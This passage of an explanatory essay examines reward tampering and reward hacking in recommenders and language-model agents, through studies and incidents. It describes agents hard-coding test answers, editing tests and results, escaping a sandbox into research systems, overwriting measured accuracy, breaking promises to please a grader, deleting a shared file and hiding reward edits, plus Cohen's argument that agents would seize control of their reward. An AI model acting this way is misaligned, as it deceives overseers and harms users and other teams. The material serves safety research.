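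With both left-wing and right-wing users, the trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training, but not on centrists, since it had no way to polarise them in this simulation. A crude alternative that picked ten articles at random and then kept showing whatever had done best got about as many clicks, but the recommender still polarised users each time the researchers retrained it.

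Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected users' preferences. Researchers can test this directly in a simulation, but no company can train a second recommender on real people whose preferences aren't affected by recommendations.

They also argue that this is closer to gaming and doesn't count as reward tampering, because the reward function still counts each click correctly and the recommender has changed only the user. It does count as tampering if true feedback means what the user would have clicked on without the recommender's influence. The choice of definition matters in practice because some proposed defences against reward tampering assume that the user's hidden preferences don't affect what the agent observes. A recommender has to observe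 clicks, which depend on those preferences. Another defence would reward the recommender according to a model of what the user liked beforehand, but, as with Bob, this would hold people to their old preferences.

### Measurements on real users

These simulations show what an algorithm can learn if users respond as the researchers assumed. Meta has published results from real users, though for chatbots rather than news feeds.

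Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart from users, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and when the researchers pushed the optimisation too far, it began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies that say goodbye are more likely to get one.

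They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. This correlation is between different users, so it doesn't show that prompting the same users to give more hearts makes them more satisfied. The prediction model's estimates had also had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of ten earlier live tests, but none of the chatbots in those tests had been trained to get hearts.

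*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots, built explicitly to raise engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team relied mainly on trained annotators for its reward because it found users' behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering. It also predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples, and regards their use in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

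Optimisation can therefore greatly change real users' logged behaviour, but neither project tested whether it changed what they want. A week-long comparison of activity can't show whether people enjoy a chatbot more or the chatbot has made them easier to please. To find out, a company could randomly assign people to a recommender trained for long-run engagement or to a short-sighted one, then give both groups the same neutral feed for a while and compare what they choose.

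### Fake users

Outsiders can corrupt the same logs. In click fraud, people or programs click on adverts to collect a fee for each click or to use up a competitor's budget. Others use fake accounts to push a video or a product up the rankings. A learner trained on the log treats such clicks like any others. They are corruption but not tampering, because the agent didn't cause them.

Rare signals are especially easy to corrupt. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, and they kept adversarial examples in the training data for their prediction model, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. In their data, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, which is about 1,000 hearts per million messages. If someone used fake accounts to add 500 more, all on one kind of reply, the fake hearts would be on only 0.05% of the messages but make up a third of all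 hearts. Han and colleagues also over-sampled hearts to 10% of the training examples, so the fakes would make up about 3.3% of the training data, some 67 times their share of the log.

The agent can make this worse without any contact with the fraudsters. If fake accounts reliably click on one kind of video, a recommender trained on clicks will show more of that kind, which gives the fake accounts more to click on.

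Companies can respond with ordinary security, such as verifying accounts and discarding suspicious records. But if a fraud filter discards sudden bursts of negative feedback because they look like a coordinated attack, it will also discard complaints from real users whom the agent has just angered. This creates another way for the agent to fail without a penalty.

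## Are automatic tests and graders a secure source of reward?

Automatic tests can be a secure source of reward if the agent only submits an answer. If it can also run commands, they often aren't secure, because the agent may be able to reach the tests or the files and services that its score depends on. Tests look like one of the most secure sources of reward outside board games because a program either passes or fails them, whereas clicks and ratings leave developers guessing what users meant.

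Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They collect tasks whose results a machine can check, such as maths problems with known answers, or bugs with tests that fail until someone fixes the bug. The model attempts each task several times, and an automatic grader scores each attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The grader may be software that runs tests or compares a final answer with a stored key, or a judge model that reads the work and gives a verdict. The learning algorithm then makes the attempts that scored above the average for that task more likely.

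Tests and answer keys avoid many of the problems with human raters. The same program normally gets the same score every time, and a friendly tone can't raise that score. When a model answers a maths problem in plain text, the secure feedback assumption holds about as well as it does in chess.

A coding agent needs more freedom, because it has to open files, install packages and run programs. Developers therefore give it a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Suppose the task is to repair a function that converts dates. The sandbox holds the program, its tests, and a script that runs the tests and writes the result to a file, which the training system collects. The agent can get a reward of 1 by repairing the function, but it can get the same reward by writing a function that recognises the dates in the tests and returns stored answers, deleting the failing test, or writing "passed" in the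 result file itself.

Storing the answers is reward gaming, because the tests ran as written but covered too few dates. Deleting the test or faking its result is tampering, because without that interference the test would have reported a failure.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark around a similar distinction, for agents that train machine-learning models and are judged by a single test score. An agent can change the code that computes or reports the score, which requires write access, or it can read the held-out test data while training, which requires only read access. In the second case, the score is computed correctly but no longer measures what the developer wanted to know. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report (Rogero, 2026), describes Cursor's review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repairs. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful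 attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### What each grader leaves within reach

How secure a grader is depends mostly on what the agent can affect:

| Grader | What the agent can affect | How it can score without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof, and sometimes the statement to be proved | Prove something easier than what the developer meant |
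| Hidden tests on a separate machine | The program it submits | Submit a program whose faults the tests miss |
| Visible tests in the sandbox | The program, the tests and often the recorded result | Store the expected answers, or change the tests or the result |
| Judge model | Everything the judge reads | Mislead the judge |

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, takes a theorem and its proof, both written in an exact language, and checks that every step follows from the rules. Barring a bug in the checker, an invalid proof fails, but the theorem may leave out part of what the developer wants. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because the developer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. If the agent also writes the theorem,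 it can choose one that is easy to prove. The developer also has to reject proofs that rely on extra assumptions, and to run the checker where the agent can't alter its report. Even with these precautions, a proof checker can't test goals that nobody can state as a theorem, such as making a website pleasant to use.

Hidden tests suit many more tasks. The agent submits a program, another machine runs it, and the agent gets back only a score. The agent can't edit the tests, but the grading machine has to run the agent's code. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. The tests stay hidden only if the grading machine keeps the programs it runs from revealing them.

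A judge model can be open to manipulation even when it runs on a separate machine from the agent, because, like a human rater, it has to read what the agent wrote. It can still work well as a one-off check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the test answers or edit the test files, then compared ways of detecting this cheating. A judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little.

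But those agents weren't training against the judge. Models that do can learn to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to trick it by impersonating it, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The robots' success classifiers also did better in fixed tests than in training.

Most real setups mix these types. A developer may run hidden tests and also leave a few visible ones in the sandbox, since programmers work better when they can test their code. The agent's easiest way to get a high score then depends on the weakest part of the setup that counts towards that score.

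### METR's tests in 2025 and after

By the middle of 2025, outside evaluators were seeing this behaviour regularly. In June of that year METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Part of it tested whether asking a model to behave would help, and Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original task | 80% |
| Stick to approaches that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
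| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per instruction. If so, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three runs, too few to conclude that mentioning the designer's intentions made things worse. Still, none of the requests in the table came close to stopping the behaviour.

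Those figures describe models that are now several generations old, but newer models still reward hack. In a METR report covering February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one task set. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. Fortune (2026) reported that, as a result, METR could not confidently assess the model's actual abilities. A model trained with a faulty grader learns the wrong behavior, and faulty grading during evaluation can keep developers from noticing.

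More capable models don't consistently cheat more. Of three studies Rogero compares, Cursor's found that cheating generally rises with capability, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found a general rise, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models. The studies used different tasks, and developers keep changing how they train models, so capability may matter less than the task or the training method.

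### Training that reinforced the search

Most published rates come from evaluations, where the model no longer learns from its score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gave a rare account of what happened during training. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

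OpenAI then reviewed a training run that had contributed to that model and found that complex cheating had become more frequent as the run went on. Agents searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the cybersecurity test. In one case OpenAI found, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its submission, and received a high reward.

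Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had suspected earlier in August that training was the key to the incident. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The break-in happened during evaluations, but the training run had rewarded some of the habits that led to it.

OpenAI's evidence does not prove that reinforcement caused the rise. A model that is getting better at using computers might probe its surroundings more even if probing never earned reward. Distinguishing these explanations would require retraining the same model with those attempts scored as failures. Still, reinforcement should produce such a rise, and the arithmetic shows where to expect it.

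Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and cheats successfully on one of them. If the other seven fail, the average score is 0.125. The cheat scores 0.875 above the average, and it is the only attempt that training makes more likely. If the task is easy, six of the others might succeed honestly and one fail. The average is then 0.875, the cheat is only 0.125 above it, and training reinforces each of the six honest successes just as much. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that the model can't do.

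Developers train models on hard tasks because the models have little left to learn from easy ones, but some hard tasks turn out to be impossible. In the OpenAI incident, the cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't reward hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions.

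OpenAI plans to use more graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. An agent will be able to earn reward by reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Cheating will then no longer be the only way to score above zero on an impossible task. The size of the reward will matter, though. Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions when asking let it avoid a penalty, and an agent could similarly learn to call difficult tasks broken.

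The other response is to close each loophole as it turns up. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still slip through. Developers can't patch hacks they haven't observed, and a successful hack looks like a good score. Patches can also fail. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions that gave its agents access to known solutions, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

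### Agents that edit their own evaluation

Isolation is even harder when the agent's task includes changing the evaluation code. A self-improving agent rewrites its own harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. In each iteration, the system proposes changes, runs the new version on some tasks, scores it, and decides whether to keep it. The underlying model may never change. Selecting which versions to keep takes the place of training, much as it did when Krueger and colleagues copied the best of many recommenders.

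*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless update in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the system saves it. Every later decision about which version to keep then relies on that number.

Wang and colleagues audited the published records of four self-improving systems, along with ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their workspaces but don't evolve their own harness. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the changes made at each iteration and flagged any that broke an obligation, such as recording results faithfully or staying within permitted files.

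| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings still in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for agents | 84.6% | Records too incomplete to trace |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | Its own coding agents | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Workspaces for research tasks | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 |

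The last column is an average over runs. A chatbot that cheats once affects one score, but an edit to the harness stays in every version descended from the edited one until it is removed. In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100 iterations.

These rates are uncertain because the auditors make errors. Wang and colleagues tested them by planting pairs of edits in real updates. Each pair had one tampered edit and one harmless edit, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained five harmless edits of that kind, and errors were independent, Luna would flag at least one of them in about 28% of iterations. AFlow's 18.3% could therefore consist largely of false alarms. False alarms can't so easily explain the higher rates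 for ADAS and HyperAgents. Luna also missed about a quarter of the tampered edits, so the rates may leave out some real tampering.

The audit's definition of tampering is also broader than the one used so far. It includes misattributed results and missing records, and by design it counts changes whether or not they raised the agent's score. The location of the findings varied by system. In HyperAgents, 59% were in the evaluation code, while in ADAS the largest share, 42%, was in the code that runs the agent. Locking the evaluation code would have prevented many of HyperAgents' problems, but fewer of those in ADAS.

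### Twenty-five scenarios

The most current comparison of models comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which launched a public tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the rates for the 20 models tested:

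| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates cover more than tampering with the scorer. They also include cases where an agent reached a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, someone asks the agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This was closer to gaming than to tampering, because the deletion did free up the space.

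All the models faced the same scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating score of 62.8% shows that these contained loopholes a model could find. Astra had the same opportunities to cheat but scored 0.8%. Some models might score low because they overlook a loophole or recognise a test, but for a model as capable as Astra, restraint seems the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

British government tests also suggest that cheating depends on the model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and that all five tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that cheating didn't correlate with capability, and that the institute attributed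 the differences to how developers had trained each model.

A model's restraint can also depend on its setup. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. With the same weights, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. A low rate in one setup is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another.

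An average can also hide how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, if it always cheated in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The second model's behaviour would be much harder to predict. The samples are also small, so the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

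A model that rarely cheats may cheat more often after further training on an insecure reward. Suppose it solves a task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and gets the reward by cheating in 0.8%. Eight out of nine rewarded attempts are then cheats, so training mostly reinforces cheating. A user who runs the model once is unlikely to see it cheat, but a developer who runs millions of attempts and trains on the successes still needs a secure grader.

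### When the instructions are unclear

Some behavior that evaluators count as cheating may follow from a reasonable reading of a vague request. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. Only a win scored, and a chess engine was available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games without mentioning it in its final report. But its developer had trained it to use tools, so it could plausibly have counted available tools as part of its ability.

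Hoang then changed the wording from "ability" to "own reasoning". Astra used the engine in one game out of ten and lost the other nine. The new prompt didn't forbid the engine, so a small clarification turned a model that always cheated, by the original standard, into one that rarely did. Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt to find the best ones, but the one-in-ten result comes from games not used in that search, so luck in the search can't explain it.

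The objection could apply to Gray Swan's numbers too. Whether deleting another team's file counts as cheating depends partly on what the agent knew about the file and what the request said. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily judge how clear the instructions were.

Clear instructions don't remove all of the cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. For four models, the stricter prompt increased cheating in some cases. The method of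 cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

A list of prohibitions can also cover only the tricks its writer thought of. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tests this by planting detectable loopholes in computer tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them, in some cases nothing. A commenter on Hoang's post argues that an experimenter can try different phrasings to see which one works, but an ordinary user needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant.

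The dispute over wording matters less to a developer who uses the score as a reward. Hoang's chess program records a win as 1 whether or not Astra used the engine. Training on that score would reinforce using the engine, even if the instructions were as clear as possible, because the games in which Astra uses it are the ones Astra wins.

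## Does an agent that can influence its reward come to pursue it?

An agent that can influence its reward can come to act on what it believes its grader rewards, and training can strengthen that tendency. Nobody has shown that a trained model values reward for its own sake.

If training reinforces Astra's use of the chess engine, the model may learn only to use an engine when it plays chess, or it may learn to work out what the scorer counts and do that. Either model would play the same chess, but the two would behave differently on other tasks.

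Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that the agent can tamper with its reward, that training would reinforce tampering, and that the trained agent aims at reward. A finished model that can edit its own test results can tamper, but nothing reinforces the tampering unless a developer trains on those results. In REALab, training did reinforce moving the blocks, and the agent moved them in most episodes. But a network that had only learned to walk up to the blocks and lift them would have done the same without aiming at reward. An agent could also aim at reward and never tamper, if doing the task well is the easiest way to get it.

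### A box that displays a number

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the process that supplies its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the reasoning with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always correctly measures how good the world is, so a badly specified goal can't be the cause of what follows. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

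The agent has to learn from experience what determines its reward. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Both explanations fit everything that has happened so far, because the two numbers have always been the same.

To find out which explanation is right, the agent can hold up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box explanation predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera explanation predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the box explanation. From then on, an agent that maximises reward should keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever happens to the world.

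Every reward passes through the camera, so the agent never receives one that matches the box but not the camera. No experiment can therefore give the agent evidence that reward tracks the box rather than the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

Designers might try holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the camera explanation still fits the data if it includes a small exception, that reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. This makes the explanation slightly more complicated, and Cohen would like to see research on whether enough such complications could lead an agent to ignore it altogether.

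The agent also has to expect the experiment to increase its total reward. Suppose it can keep the box at 0.6, assigns the camera explanation only a 1% probability, and would lose one step's reward by making the paper sign. If the camera explanation is right, the sign adds 0.4 to the reward on every later step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per remaining step, so the experiment is worth the lost 0.6 if more than 150 steps remain.

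The full argument has six assumptions, and Cohen describes cases where most of them fail:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that a fixed set of habits can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of an experiment | Agents deliberately designed to plan differently |
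| It doesn't start out nearly certain that reward comes from the task itself | A chess program |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent that can only show text to a person in a sealed room |
| It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen gives no exception |

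The chess program does not meet the third assumption because the explanation that it gets reward for winning is much simpler than one involving a computer on Earth that registers wins. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work needs little more to represent the camera explanation.

The last two assumptions concern whether people could stop the agent. The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens and eliminate anyone who might remove it. It could always use more energy to protect the camera, so it would compete with people for resources.

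Cohen doesn't expect such an agent to tamper openly before it could defend its control of the reward, because people would notice and switch it off. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting how weaker agents will behave. When a model edits a test file today, that is some evidence that models can tamper, but poor evidence for this route to tampering, which requires long-term planning.

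### Reinforcement without a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward usually shapes an agent without becoming its goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. An agent can therefore work hard and earn a lot of reward without being a reward optimiser.

Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the agent must enjoy. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates, but it has no reason to press it, because its training has reinforced computations about rubbish, not about getting updates.

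Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, but most people don't try to have as many as possible.

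In Turner's view, mathematical proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward also don't settle whether a real agent will pursue reward. The proofs require far more exploration than one can do, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An intelligent agent might even avoid reward on purpose. For example, a robot that cares about clearing rubbish might not press the button because it foresees that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

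The same robot might still tamper with its reward to protect a goal other than reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

Turner's claim mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world, and Turner allows that reward could still be a secondary motive. Turner also accepts that an agent that hits the button by accident early in training would learn to hit it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of hitting it. REALab's agents lacked this protection because the blocks were within reach from the start.

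In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game, it must find out what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He considers evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live. A learning algorithm can also train on imagined situations and remove habits that would earn less reward in them.

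Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that keeps learning what its goal is from a signal it can affect, and that plans far enough ahead to investigate the signal. Turner assumes that training reinforces mostly computations about the task before the agent has thought much about reward. Language models don't fit either description well. They have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have computations about the grader that training could reinforce. Turner acknowledged that the essay hadn't analysed how this kind of pretraining changes the starting point.

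But a language model usually doesn't observe its reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the model after each batch of attempts, and the model can only infer from the task what the grader will check. If it pursues anything like reward, it has to rely on its beliefs about the grader, and researchers can change those beliefs.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The CoastRunners boat doesn't meet this definition because it had no concept of a grader.

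Sometimes a model makes this tendency obvious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number and given what looked like stray metadata showing that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and a capable one may treat any mention of a grader as a test. Some models chose what users wanted because they expected graders to reward that choice.

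The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, papers, memos and other documents that treated an invented fact as true. In one set, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. In a matching set, users prefer for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing. The researchers trained one copy of a model on both sets, about 4,600 documents each, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents described models acting on these preferences, so neither copy had examples to imitate.

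Both copies then did the same programming tasks. For a feature f, such as list comprehensions, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party opposes it − rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader opposes it

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means the two parties had equal influence, and a negative gap means the other party had more.

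The documents need to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early experiments, the researchers instilled one party's preference at a time, and the results were misleading. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model could adopt the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it, unless the documents ruled that out.

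Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The method identified the intended party in most other comparisons, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's existing preference for the grader, which training had to overcome. Their explanation is plausible, but the result also shows that the method can identify a different party from the one a model's trainers intended.

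### More training, more attention to the grader

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, using three neutral choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the others grew from the early to the late checkpoint. They measured this trend as a gap in log-odds, which still registers changes when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test of broken promises, while results on some other tasks were mixed.

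The promise test also let them study honesty. To finish a programming task, the model needs a restricted tool. To get the access rights for that tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise:

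| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. But it reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if the checkpoint gave up, so it made the promise and then broke it.

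The late checkpoint was already dishonest at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The documents had a larger effect on the other copy, which mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that preferred finishing the task. That copy would look trustworthy in an ordinary evaluation, but its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, also found a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

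Training that rewards cheating also widened the grader gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. This training raised the mean grader gap of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 33 points to 86. It raised that of Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had also judged that this model had a weaker tendency to cheat after training. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. Still, the documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't by itself explain why the models wrote their loops differently.

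### Why does the model follow the grader?

A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect another goal, for example because it expects low scores to lead to retraining. The grader gap can't distinguish these two cases, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The two kinds of model could behave very differently once graders no longer have power over them, since the one protecting another goal would have no further reason to seek approval.

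The gap doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser either. A model that writes list comprehensions for the grader still finishes the program, but to meet the definition it would have to give up the finished program for a higher score. Breaking a promise comes closer to Cohen's concern because the model overrides what it believes its developers want, but it does so to complete a task. Neither result shows a model trying to take over its source of reward.

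The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The documents might be more convincing about one party than another, which could distort the size of a gap. That wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents, but the trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. If the method found no gap in a new model, researchers couldn't tell whether the model ignored its grader or failed to recall the documents.

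Other models provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The Fable result suggests that awareness of the grader affected what the model did, though a model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval.

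### From flattery to editing the reward

A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in ways that no one rewarded. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early test of this, put a language model through a series of environments with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. At the end, it had access to a version of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward.

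The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, a low rate of about 1 in 730, and in seven of those 45 it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 33,000. The first model had never been trained in the environment where it could edit its reward, so the behaviour must have carried over from the earlier stages of training.

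Training the model to be harmless as well made no significant difference to the tampering. Training away its flattery greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. A developer who had corrected the visible flattery could therefore have missed the tampering, which was rarer and more serious.

Much of this setup was artificial. Anthropic designed the environments to reward dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad in which to plan. Even then, the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. A model that primarily wanted a high reward and recognised the opportunity would probably have edited it far more often. But the trials measured only what carried over from earlier training. If the researchers had then trained the model on the edited rewards, those 45 successes might have been enough to make the behaviour common.

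### Cheating learned in real coding environments

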